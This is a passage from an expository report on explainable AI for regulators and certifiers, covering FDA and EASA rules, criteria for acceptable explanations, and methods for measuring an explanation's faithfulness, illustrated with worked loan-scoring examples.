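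The exemption does not cover software that analyzes X-rays, however well it explains its findings, or software that gives treatment advice directly to patients. The FDA also considers whether the doctor has time to review the software's reasoning properly before acting, so a program that warns of an imminent emergency is unlikely to qualify.

FDA guidance sets out what a doctor needs for independent review. The software or its labelling should describe the intended patients, the inputs, the method in plain language, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. It should also point out relevant problems with the individual case, such as missing data. In January 2026, the FDA revised its 2022 guidance. It no longer intends to enforce device requirements for software that offers only one recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met.

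This test gives developers a reason to prefer readable models. A treatment program based on an additive model could show the doctor what each feature contributed, and a doctor who saw that asthma had lowered a pneumonia patient's predicted risk could reject the advice. A program based on a neural network could display a clinical guideline passage that supports its recommendation. A plausible passage might help the doctor judge whether the advice is sound even if it had no influence on the network's output and so was not a faithful explanation of it.

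The FDA does not review exempt software before it is sold, so it does not check whether the software's explanations are accurate. The maker decides whether its product meets the conditions for exemption, and the FDA can intervene later if it disagrees. In effect, the law lets a doctor's review of each recommendation replace the FDA's review of the product. This is reasonable only if doctors can spot bad advice from the information they receive.

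Software that fails the test must follow the normal rules for devices, which have no general requirement to explain individual outputs. The FDA mainly considers whether the device is safe and effective for its intended use. In 2018, it authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. The program's output is a recommendation either to refer the patient to a specialist or to repeat the test in 12 months, and no doctor has to interpret the image. In a study of 900 patients, it correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without it.

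In 2024, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published transparency principles that recommend telling manufacturers' users how a device reaches its results when that information is available. The principles are not binding, and by including the words "when available", the regulators accept that some devices will lack this information.

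## What makes an explanation acceptable?

Rules on loans, automated decisions and medical software describe a good explanation with words such as "accurate", "clear" and "meaningful". An assessor needs more definite criteria to decide whether a particular explanation passes, and several bodies have proposed some. EASA lists five attributes that explanations for end users should have. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) wrote *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2023) identified twelve properties and used them to review how more than 300 papers had evaluated new explanation methods. ISO/IEC TS 6254, an international technical specification, instead describes methods for meeting different groups' explainability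 objectives over a system's life cycle.

Most of the criteria concern one of three questions.

| Question | EASA | NIST | Nauta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it true of the model? | Validity | Explanation accuracy | Correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity |
| Can the recipient use it? | Understandability, relevance, level of abstraction | Meaningfulness | Compactness, composition, covariate complexity, contrastivity, confidence, context, coherence, controllability |
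| Does it arrive in time? | Timeliness | None | None |

The table omits two of NIST's principles. One is that the system supplies an explanation, whatever its quality. The other, "knowledge limits", is that a system should operate only in the conditions it was designed for and only when it is confident enough in its output. For example, a bird classifier given a picture of an apple should report that it found no bird. Like EASA's monitoring objectives, this principle concerns when to trust the output, not the quality of an explanation.

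### Whether the recipient can use it

Under objective EXP-11, explanations must be clear and unambiguous. Under EXP-12, they must also be relevant, meaning the user can judge from them whether the system's decision is appropriate. EASA suggests six kinds of content that might help. For a system that recommends a diversion airport, these could be its goal, the conditions it was trained for, how it usually weighs the factors, which features of the present situation it considered, how it traded fuel against time, and where its weather data came from. The data source matters because two pilots with different weather reports could disagree about the recommendation without knowing why.

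EXP-13 covers the level of abstraction, or how much detail the explanation contains. This depends on the user's expertise, the time available and how far the user trusts the system. EASA expects users who trust a system to accept less detail. They probably do, but designing on that basis is risky, because a pilot who has stopped checking suggested radio frequencies after 200 correct ones would have the least information for noticing that the next one is wrong. EXP-14 adds that users should be able to adjust the level of detail if the system allows customisation, so a trusting pilot could also choose the least detailed setting.

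EASA does not judge an explanation by how much it increases the user's trust in the system. It points out that an explanation warning of a malfunction will not increase trust, though it may be what the user needs.

Nauta and colleagues divide usability into more specific properties. Compactness is the explanation's size, composition is its format, and covariate complexity is how hard its features are to understand. Contrastivity is how well the explanation distinguishes this outcome from others, and confidence is whether it includes accurate information about uncertainty. Context is how well it fits the user's needs, and controllability is how much the user can interact with it.

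The remaining property, coherence, is agreement with what people already know. Certifiers should handle it carefully, because an explanation can be useful precisely when it disagrees with that knowledge. For example, a heat map showing that a classifier relied on snow to tell wolves from huskies would be useful for this reason. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* proposes using explanations of single predictions to check whether a model agrees with expected clinical reasoning. *Explainable AI* (2026) proposes evaluating explanations against conservation laws and other physical knowledge as part of certification.

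Checking whether explanations agree with existing knowledge is a good test of a model if the explanations are already known to be faithful. If an explanation implies that an aircraft gets heavier as it burns fuel, either the model or the explanation is wrong, and the test cannot show which. If an explanation agrees with physics but is unfaithful, the model may still contain the error. An assessor should therefore establish that an explanation is faithful before using this test to judge the model, and should never reject an explanation merely because it looks wrong.

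### Whether it arrives in time

Only EASA has a separate criterion for timing. Under EXP-15, the applicant decides when each explanation will be available, and under EXP-16 the user can ask for more detail.

Pilots get some of the explanation before the flight, in training. EASA calls what they learn there "latent explainability", because they can use it later to work out why the system did something. During the flight, a system that can lower the undercarriage should tell the crew before doing so, since the change affects the aircraft's performance and might startle them. EASA says information about short-term actions should generally come before the action, while strategic information can come during it. In a time-critical situation, the explanation can wait until afterwards.

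This advice is hard to apply to a sudden manoeuvre to avoid another aircraft, because the manoeuvre is both short-term and time-critical. A sensible compromise would be to announce the manoeuvre beforehand in a word or two and give the reasons once the aircraft is safe.

### Whether it is true

An explanation can be clear, relevant and prompt but false. The second lender's income rule, for example, would satisfy most of the usability criteria. Phillips and colleagues therefore make accuracy a separate principle, and distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision, because either can be accurate without the other.

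In the list by Nauta and colleagues, correctness means faithfulness to the model, and completeness is how much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers. Consistency means that the same model and input produce the same explanation, and continuity means that similar inputs produce similar ones. Both are forms of stability, which is necessary but proves little by itself, because a program that explained every refusal as "low income", whatever the actual reason, would be perfectly stable.

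EASA addresses the truth of explanations in objective EXP-17, under which the applicant should "ensure the validity of the specified explanation" for each output relevant to the user's tasks. The 2024 paper describes anticipated means of compliance (ways an applicant might show that it has met an objective) for EXP-11 to EXP-16, but not for EXP-17.

Three nearby objectives, EXP-10, EXP-18 and EXP-19, also lack them, but applicants can fairly easily guess what to submit for those. For instance, EXP-18 calls for procedures for responding to the monitors, so the applicant can submit the training material. No document is as obvious a choice for EXP-17. EASA notes that the methods an applicant chose for explanations to developers may also help with explanations to end users, but choosing a saliency method is not evidence that its maps are correct.

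EASA's later publications add little guidance for applicants. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) says that the level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context, but describes no way to show that an explanation is valid. EASA's 2025 rulemaking proposal responds to a section of the AI Act that includes Articles 13 and 14, neither of which prescribes a test of whether an explanation is true. The third issue of the concept paper still separates explanations for end users from those for developers, according to the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026). EASA released both the rulemaking text and the third issue as proposals, so neither was final when it appeared.

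### When the criteria conflict

Phillips and colleagues observe that a detailed explanation may be accurate but useless to some audiences, while a brief one may be easy to understand but leave out much of what the system did. They compare this with a neuroscientist who describes the same finding differently to a colleague and to a student. A pilot or doctor may need the omitted details to decide what to do.

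Suppose a passenger has a heart attack and a system recommends a diversion airport after comparing six airports on ten factors each. A complete explanation would contain at least 60 values. A pilot who needed two seconds to read each value would take two minutes, during which an airliner flying at 450 knots covers 15 nautical miles. The designers might instead display the three factors that added most to the recommended airport's score: "long runway, good weather, 24 minutes away".

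The pilot knows that another airport is 18 minutes away and also has a long runway and good weather, so the recommendation looks like a mistake. The system chose the more distant airport because the drive from there to a hospital takes 12 minutes instead of 30, which makes the total journey 36 minutes instead of 48. The short explanation was true, but it omitted this deciding factor because the designers selected factors by their contribution to the score, not by whether they distinguished the two airports.

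The contrastive explanation "6 minutes more flying, 18 minutes less by road" would avoid this without being much longer. The pilot could then check the part that matters, for example by asking the controller whether the hospital can take the patient. But this explanation compares only two airports, so a pilot considering a third would need to request another comparison, which EXP-16 would allow.

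Some conflicts are harder to avoid through design. In *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health*, Mamun, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh (2026) argue that an alert from a system that detects abnormally high or low blood glucose may not be enough to prevent such events, and that a counterfactual explanation could show what to change. A similar system might predict that a patient's glucose will fall too low overnight, using a sensor that takes a reading every five minutes, or 288 a day. An attribution for every reading would be complete, but a doctor on a ward round could not use it.

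The counterfactual might be "with two units less insulin this evening, there would be no alert". This is short, it arrives before the doctor prescribes the dose, and anyone can verify it by running the model again. But suppose the prediction depends mainly on a sharp fall in the previous night's readings, caused by the patient lying on the sensor. The doctor would have recognised the false readings on a graph, but the counterfactual doesn't mention them. A doctor who followed it would reduce the insulin unnecessarily and might leave the patient's glucose too high.

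The counterfactual is exactly true of the model, so a test of faithfulness would not catch this problem. Displaying the graph beside it would help, but doctors would have more to read for every patient whose sensor worked properly. To decide whether the graph is worth the extra reading, the developers would need to know how often such false readings occur and how often doctors notice them.

### Three kinds of evaluation

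*Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes three ways to evaluate explanations, which differ in whether people take part and how realistic the task is.

Application-grounded evaluation uses real users and real tasks. For example, airline pilots might use the diversion system in a simulator while flying the aircraft and talking to the controller, and researchers would measure the quality and speed of their decisions. This is the best way to test relevance and timeliness, because both depend on the user's other work. It is also slow and expensive, and it is a poor test of truth. Pilots may decide well because the explanation gave a sensible argument for the recommendation, even if that argument had nothing to do with how the model reached it.

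In human-grounded evaluation, people perform a simplified task, and they need not be experts. They might predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, or choose which of two explanations they prefer. Such experiments can cheaply test an explanation's understandability, format and length, but they can't show whether it helps a busy pilot.

The task given to participants determines what the experiment measures. People asked which explanation they prefer might well choose the income rule over a true explanation that mentioned the applicant's district, so the experiment would measure plausibility. If they had to predict the lender's decisions using the income rule, they would be wrong about 20 of the 200 applicants, and the researchers would see that the rule left something out.

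Functionally-grounded evaluation uses computation without people. *EXCODER* (2026), a study of models that classify time series, applies it to several of the twelve properties. The study tests completeness by keeping or deleting the parts of the input named in the explanation and checking the effect on the output. It tests continuity by varying the input slightly and checking whether the explanation stays much the same. It assesses coherence by comparing different explanation methods, although methods that agree may share the same error.

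Computation is the most practical way to test faithfulness and stability, since a program can check thousands of explanations. A program can also measure an explanation's length, but not whether anyone understands it. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider computational evaluation most appropriate when experiments with people have already validated the measure. They also accept it for immature methods, or where experiments on people would be unethical.

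Each kind of evaluation therefore leaves some criteria untested, and an applicant would usually need more than one kind. Few explanation methods have been evaluated that thoroughly. Nauta and colleagues found that one in three papers relied only on anecdotal evidence, typically a few convincing-looking examples, and that only one in five evaluated its method with users.

### Who should set the pass mark

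None of EASA's explainability objectives, NIST's principles or the twelve properties sets a minimum score for an explanation. The official commentary on US credit notices comes a little closer by advising that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant, but this concerns the length of a notice rather than its accuracy.

EASA leaves much of the decision to applicants, who define what makes an explanation relevant, how detailed it should be and when it should appear. Applicants know the task and the product best, but they have an interest in choosing a standard that their product already meets. EASA could limit this problem by agreeing on a pass mark with the applicant before testing begins. A standards committee might set common pass marks for narrow types of product, such as takeover warnings, where the audience and the time available vary little.

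A single pass mark for all explanations would be hard to justify. Phillips and colleagues deliberately allow flexibility in how people measure an explanation's accuracy, because different audiences need different amounts of detail. An average can also hide serious failures, as the 90% agreement between the income rule and the lender's model did. A useful pass mark would have to apply separately to each important group or operating condition.

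The number of people available for testing also limits how strict a pass mark can be. Suppose the authority wants at least 90% of pilots to understand a warning correctly. If 18 out of 20 pilots do, the observed rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate exceeds 90%, the applicant would need to test 29 randomly chosen pilots with no failures (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). For a rate of 99%, it would need 299, again with no failures. High pass marks are therefore more realistic for properties that a computer can test.

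For those properties, the authority must specify the test as well as the required score, because the same explanation can score well on one measure of faithfulness and badly on another. The authority also needs a way to check the applicant's figures. EASA's 2026 conference paper suggests that authorities consider what audit access they need, what they can review directly and what may need independent assessment. Someone other than the applicant would have to run the model to verify a faithfulness score.

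## How is an explanation's faithfulness to the model measured?

Assessors usually measure faithfulness by changing the input, running the model again and comparing the change in output with what the explanation implied. The researchers who cut the source tag out of horse pictures did this informally when they watched the classifier's confidence fall. To turn this check into a number, assessors have to choose what to remove, what to put in its place and how to score the result.

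### A refusal score with three features

Suppose a third lender calculates a refusal score from three yes-or-no features. x₁ is 1 if one credit agency reports a missed payment, x₂ is 1 if a second agency does, and x₃ is 1 if the applicant has high debts. The score is

s(x) = 0.1 + 0.6·max(x₁, x₂) + 0.2·x₃

A report from either agency adds 0.6 to the score, and a report from the second agency adds nothing. An applicant with all three marks against her, written (1, 1, 1), scores 0.9, and the lender refuses her. Removing a feature here means setting it to 0.

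The simplest attribution method removes one feature at a time and records how far the score falls. Removing either agency's report leaves the score at 0.9, because the other agency's report remains. Removing the high debts lowers it to 0.7. The attributions are therefore (0, 0, 0.2). They are correct for single removals, but they assign nothing to the missed payment, which accounts for three-quarters of the difference between this applicant's score and that of an applicant with a clean record.

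*Shapley values* divide the credit differently. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. The calculation starts with a clean record, which scores 0.1, and adds the features one by one, noting how much each raises the score. That amount can depend on the order, so a feature's Shapley value is its average over all orders. Three features have six possible orders. In three of them x₁ comes before x₂ and adds 0.6, and in the other three it adds nothing, so its average is 0.3. The average for x₂ is also 0.3. High debts add 0.2 in every order. The Shapley values are therefore (0.3, 0.3, 0.2), which add up to 0.8, the whole difference between 0.1 and 0.9.

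In general, if F is the set of all features and v(S) is the score when only the features in S are present, the value for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For x₁, this share is 1/3 when nothing comes before it, 1/6 when only x₂ does, 1/6 when only x₃ does, and 1/3 when both do. The sum is (1/3)(0.6) + (1/6)(0) + (1/6)(0.6) + (1/3)(0) = 0.3, as before.

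Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave a mathematical reason to prefer these values. Once somebody has fixed what removing a feature means, Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties:

- The attributions and the starting value add up to the model's output.
- A missing feature gets no credit.
- If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its attribution does not fall.

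SHAP usually estimates Shapley values, because an exact calculation has to consider every subset of the features, and 40 features have about 1.1 trillion subsets.

The one-at-a-time attributions lack the first property, since they add up to 0.2 instead of 0.8. But an assessor learns little by testing for it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, points out that methods built to add up pass such a test trivially. Shapley values can also mislead an applicant. If she reads that the first agency's report contributed 0.3, she might pay to have it corrected and find that her score had not moved.

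### Infidelity and faithfulness correlation

An attribution can serve as a prediction. If the assessor removes several features, the score should fall by the sum of their attributions. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measure the average squared error of this prediction and call it infidelity:

INFD(φ) = E[ ( I·φ − [ s(x) − s(x − I) ] )² ]

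Here, I is the change to the input, which the assessor draws from a chosen distribution, and E is the average over those draws. I·φ multiplies each feature's change by its attribution and adds the results. In the example, each removed feature changes by 1, so I·φ is the sum of the removed features' attributions. Lower infidelity is better, and zero means every prediction was exact.

The applicant's three features allow seven different removals:

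| Features removed | New score | Actual fall | Fall predicted by (0, 0, 0.2) | Fall predicted by (0.3, 0.3, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| x₂ | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| x₃ | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If the assessor makes only single removals, the infidelity is 0 for the one-at-a-time attributions and (0.09 + 0.09 + 0)/3 = 0.06 for the Shapley values. If the assessor gives all seven removals equal weight, the one-at-a-time attributions are wrong by 0.6 twice, for an infidelity of 0.72/7 ≈ 0.103, and the Shapley values are wrong by 0.3 four times, for an infidelity of 0.36/7 ≈ 0.051. The ranking reverses, although the model, the applicant and the two explanations are unchanged.

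The reversal occurs because each explanation does best on the test that matches how it was built. Yeh and colleagues prove that one-at-a-time attributions have the lowest possible infidelity for single removals, and that Shapley values have the lowest possible infidelity under a particular weighting of the subsets. That weighting in effect forces the attributions to add up to the full 0.8.

When all seven removals are weighted equally, the attributions (0.225, 0.225, 0.125) have the lowest infidelity, 0.032. Their prediction is wrong for all seven removals, but none of the errors is large. A developer who knows which removals the assessor will use can calculate such an explanation in advance, so the assessor shouldn't let the developer choose the removals.

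Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, use a correlation instead of an error. They fix the number of features to remove, k, and calculate

faithfulness = corr( Σ φᵢ over i in S, s(x) − s(x with S removed) )

across the subsets S of size k. A value of 1 means that the predicted falls rise and fall exactly in line with the actual ones, and −1 means that they move in opposite directions.

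When the assessor removes one feature at a time from the refusal score, the one-at-a-time attributions get a perfect 1. The Shapley values get −1, because they give the most credit to the two features whose removal changes nothing. When the assessor removes two features at a time, the Shapley values get 1 and the one-at-a-time attributions get −1. The results are extreme because, with only three features, the refusal score can fall by only two different amounts for each k, the number of features removed. A model with more features would usually give values in between, but they could still depend on k.

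Correlation also ignores scale. Attributions of (30, 30, 20) would score as well as (0.3, 0.3, 0.2), although they predict falls a hundred times too large. This matters if the explanation gives the number of points each reason took off the score, but not if the lender only wants to rank its reasons. Bhatt and colleagues also acknowledge that their estimates may be inaccurate, since they sample the subsets instead of testing them all, and there are about 138 billion ways to choose 20 features out of 40.

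### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

A rationale has no numbers, so it makes no prediction of how far the score will fall. An assessor can still check whether the model needed the named features, and whether they are enough without the others. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a set of tests built on seven collections of text, define a measure for each. For a rationale R,

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

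sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

where s is the model's probability for the answer it originally gave. High comprehensiveness is good because it means that the model lost confidence without the rationale. Sufficiency is a gap, so despite its name a low value is good.

The refusal score shows how comprehensiveness and sufficiency can conflict. The rationale {x₁}, the first agency's report, has a comprehensiveness of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, because the second agency's report makes up for its loss. Its sufficiency gap is only 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. The rationale {x₃}, high debts, has a comprehensiveness of 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 and a sufficiency gap of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. The debts therefore rank higher on comprehensiveness and the report ranks higher on sufficiency. Both results are correct, because the report alone would nearly produce the score, but removing it doesn't change the score. Shanklin and colleagues prove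 that infidelity can also conflict with either measure.

A rationale that names all three features has a comprehensiveness of 0.8 and a gap of 0, the best possible values, but doesn't show the applicant which feature mattered most. Assessors therefore have to control for the rationale's length. To test methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues use the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn as the rationale and average the results. They also report the values for words chosen at random.

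Comprehensiveness scores need to be compared with a random control. On film reviews, random words scored 0.058, so removing almost anything made the model slightly less sure. LIME, which fits a simple model around one output, scored 0.187. Attention weights, which are numbers inside the network that govern how much it draws on each word, scored 0.129. But attention weights agreed much better with the passages that people had marked as reasons, scoring 0.417 out of 1 against LIME's 0.280. An assessor who judged the explanations by whether they looked right would therefore have chosen attention weights, even though LIME was better at finding the words the model depended on.

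Some results were odd. In a task about the findings of medical trials, for example, one method had a sufficiency gap of −0.138, so the model was more confident when given only a few fragments of the article than when given the whole text. Perhaps the fragments contained the best evidence and the rest was a distraction, but the model may also behave unpredictably on fragments.

### Deletion and insertion curves

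For images, assessors often remove pixels gradually. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) first remove the pixels that a saliency map ranks as most important, and plot the model's confidence against the fraction removed. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall early, so a smaller area under this deletion curve is better. The insertion curve starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the most important pixels first, so a larger area is better.

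One reason to test faithfulness without relying on human opinion is that a map that correctly shows the model using the background would score lower if assessors compared it with a person's outline of the object.

The refusal score has only three features, so each removal covers a third of the horizontal axis. The areas in the table below come from joining the points with straight lines.

| Order of importance | Scores during deletion | Deletion area | Scores during insertion | Insertion area |
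|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.567 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.633 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 0.9, 0.9, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.700 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.700 |
| x₃, x₁, x₂ | 0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.633 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.567 |

The Shapley values give the first order and the one-at-a-time attributions give the last, with ties going to x₁. The Shapley order does better than the one-at-a-time order on both curves, but the middle order is the best for insertion and the worst for deletion. An explanation scores better on insertion if it puts one agency's report first and its duplicate last, and better on deletion if it puts both reports at the top.

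*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) favours deletion because it starts with the real image and tests the model on inputs close to it, while insertion starts with an arbitrary picture such as a black square. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) uses deletion twice. It divides each image into 196 patches and sets them to zero one by one, first from least to most important and then in reverse, and subtracts the area under the second curve from the area under the first. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the paper's own method scored 0.382 and its closest rival 0.369. On ordinary deletion, which removes the most important patches first, the rival did slightly better (an area of 0.161 against 0.165, where lower is better).

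### How well a simple stand-in matches the model

LIME includes a measure of faithfulness in the way it builds an explanation. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, take an input x, create many altered versions of it, and run the model f on each. They then look for a simple model g, usually a weighted sum of a few features, that keeps this error low:

L = Σ π(z) · ( f(z) − g(z) )²

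The sum covers the altered inputs z. The weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D from the original input x grows, and σ sets how fast it shrinks. A small L means the stand-in gives nearly the same outputs as the model near x. The 90% agreement between the second lender's income rule and its network was a cruder measure of the same kind, for the whole model.

The explanation of the refusal score depends heavily on σ. If all eight possible applications count equally, the best weighted sum is 0.25 + 0.3x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.2x₃. Its weights equal the Shapley values, but it gives the applicant 1.05 instead of 0.9, and the real model cannot give anyone a score as high as 1.05. If σ is so small that only the applicant and her nearest neighbours count, the weights approach (0, 0, 0.2), the one-at-a-time attributions. LIME can therefore produce either explanation, and each has a low error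 in the neighbourhood used to fit it.

Ribeiro and colleagues recognise that a weighted sum may fail if the model curves sharply even near the input. They suggest estimating the explanation's faithfulness on the altered inputs and showing the user the estimate. They also give the example of a model that labels every sepia photograph "retro". An explanation that can only keep or remove patches of the picture cannot express that reason, whatever the value of σ.

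### When removal makes the input strange

The third lender's features can all be 0, so every altered application could belong to a real person. Removing part of an input is rarely this safe, because the result may be unlike anything in the training data. Examples include a photograph with a grey square in it, a sentence with its verb missing, and a table in which an adult borrower's age has been "removed" by setting it to zero. The model may then change its answer because the input is strange, even if the removed part was unimportant.

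The replacement can create false evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that if an assessor restores an oval patch of pixels to a plain background, the model may classify it as a balloon with high confidence. They avoid this in the insertion test by starting from a blurred picture, which has no sharp edges. For deletion, they fill the gaps with a constant colour instead, because a good classifier can often identify the content of a small blurred region from its surroundings.

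Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large the effect could be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network classified 76.68% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But new networks trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered pictures still contained most of the information needed to classify them, and the original network failed mainly because it had never learned to ignore the filler.

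Comparing an explanation with random removal only partly corrects for the unusual inputs that removal creates, because one map may remove a compact block and another thousands of scattered dots, and the resulting images may not be equally unlike the model's training data. Yeh and colleagues recommend removing square patches from images, since removing scattered pixels loses little information while their neighbours remain.

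*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast MRI scans, lists the fill and the size of the patches among the choices that still affect the results of these tests. Another is whether the assessor tracks the model's confidence in its own answer or in the correct one. Suppose a model wrongly calls a scan healthy because of a bright artefact, and the explanation highlights the artefact. Removing the artefact should lower the model's confidence in "healthy" and raise its confidence in "tumour". An assessor who tracked "tumour", the correct answer, and expected confidence to fall would mark down a good explanation.

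*Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) presents a method meant to separate real evidence from other reasons for a change in a model's output. On the ImageNet-9 image set, changing how image patches were revealed raised the model's total response by roughly 80%. Most of the increase came from what the method classes as contradiction and fragility, and little from evidence. An assessor who looked only at the total would have seen a much stronger effect, even though support for the explanation had grown little.

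### Removing pixels and retraining the model

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. They compute a saliency map for every training and test picture and replace each picture's highest-ranked pixels with the average colour. They then train new networks from scratch on the altered pictures and measure their accuracy. They repeat this for several fractions of the pixels, training five networks for each. The new networks learn to ignore the filler, so a large fall in accuracy suggests that the removed pixels carried useful information.

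The ROAR study tested 18 ways of computing heat maps on 540 altered datasets. Several popular methods were no better than choosing pixels at random. The two that clearly beat random choice both combined many maps computed from noisy copies of the picture, one by averaging their squares and the other by taking their variance. This is a serious reason for caution about heat maps in a certification file, but it does not show that the other methods describe the original network incorrectly, because ROAR does not run that network on the altered pictures.

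Suppose a lender's model reads only the first agency's report, and the second agency's report almost always agrees with it. The rationale "first agency's report" would be correct. But if the assessor deleted that feature and retrained the model, the new model would learn to use the second report and be almost as accurate, so the correct rationale would look unimportant. Hooker and colleagues recognize this problem with duplicated information, and they remove different fractions of the features partly to detect a sudden fall in accuracy when the last copy is removed. They also accept that the retrained network is not the one that produced the explanations.

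An experiment on artificial data, offered in support of retraining, also shows the difference retraining makes. Only four of the 16 features carried a signal, and all 16 contained the same background noise. The experiment tested the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as those features were removed, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12, or 75% of the features, were gone.

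But a model fitted to such data would generally have used the 12 "useless" features to subtract the noise from the other four, much as noise-cancelling headphones use a microphone that picks up no music. Removing them would have disabled the original model. The ranking was wrong about which features carried the signal, which is what ROAR tests, but it was less wrong about which ones the model relied on. Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their common framework for measures of faithfulness because it changes the model as well as the input. A developer who wants to know which data are worth collecting might prefer ROAR, but a certifier is approving a particular model and needs to know how that model behaves.

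### Filling the gap with something realistic

Later methods try to avoid both the strange inputs and the full computation that retraining requires. One, ROAD, fills the gaps with values estimated from the rest of the picture and keeps the original model. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) reports that ROAD's developers also found a problem with retraining, which is that the shape of the removed area can reveal the answer. If a method always cuts a bird-shaped hole out of pictures of birds, a retrained network can recognise the hole. However, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias in both ROAR and ROAD related to how blurry the maps are.

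*F-Fidelity* (2024) trains the original network a little further, so that inputs with missing parts are less unfamiliar to it. In its experiments on several types of data, this method judged the quality of explanations more reliably than earlier measures did. The objection to ROAR still applies, though less strongly, because the assessor is testing a model slightly different from the original. An authority that accepted such a score would also want evidence that the extra training had not changed how the model handles ordinary inputs.

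Another approach, described in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025), uses an image generator to repaint the removed patches with plausible content that matches the classifier's second choice. If the classifier ranks "dog" first and "fox" second for a picture, the generator repaints the important patches to look like a fox. The test replaces between 10% and 50% of the picture, because beyond that the generator often adds another object instead. A fox next to an intact dog could change the classifier's answer without showing which parts of the dog mattered. The method also works only for things the generator can draw well, which could rule out cracks in a turbine blade or rare tumours.

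The November 2026 paper on detectors that flag unusual events in video also regenerates the input and leaves the model unchanged. As a control, it deletes the same number of items at random, so that an assessor can separate the effect of the deleted content from the effect of deletion itself. This control takes little extra work, and a certifier could ask for it with almost any of these measures.

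Realistic replacements have a less obvious drawback, which the refusal score illustrates. Suppose the two agencies always agree, half of all applicants have a missed payment, and the lender changes its model to 0.1 + 0.6x₁ + 0.2x₃, which uses the first agency's report but not the second's. If removing a feature means setting it to 0, the Shapley value is 0.6 for the first report and 0 for the second, which correctly describes the model.

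Lundberg and Lee define removal differently for SHAP. They average the model's output over people who match the applicant on the remaining features, so the calculation never includes an impossible applicant. But the first agency's report can be inferred from the second's, so learning either one raises the expected contribution of x₁ from 0.3 to 0.6. The Shapley formula splits this rise equally, giving each report 0.15, even though the model never uses the second.

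SHAP programs often simplify the calculation by treating the features as independent. This attributes none of the score to the second report, but it tests the model on applicants whose two reports disagree, and no such people exist in this example. That is the better compromise for a US credit notice, because using realistic replacements could lead the notice to list a factor the lender never scored.

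## Why do the measures disagree, and which can be trusted?

A lender that runs two explanation methods on the same loan refusal may get two different lists of reasons. It could use a measure of faithfulness to choose between them, but another measure might favour the other list. This can happen even when the score uses only three features, and studies of real models show that it is common.

### How often explanation methods disagree

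Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often run into disagreements between methods. They cared whether the methods picked the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs. One had seen two explanations of a loan refusal, one counting bankruptcy towards refusal and the other counting it against. All but one of the 25 thought the raw numbers were not comparable between methods.

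The researchers then used four datasets to compare LIME, a version of SHAP and four methods based on gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. On a neural network trained to predict COMPAS scores, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. Agreement was much higher when LIME and SHAP ranked whole regions of a photograph (a correlation of 0.90), but two gradient methods that ranked single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

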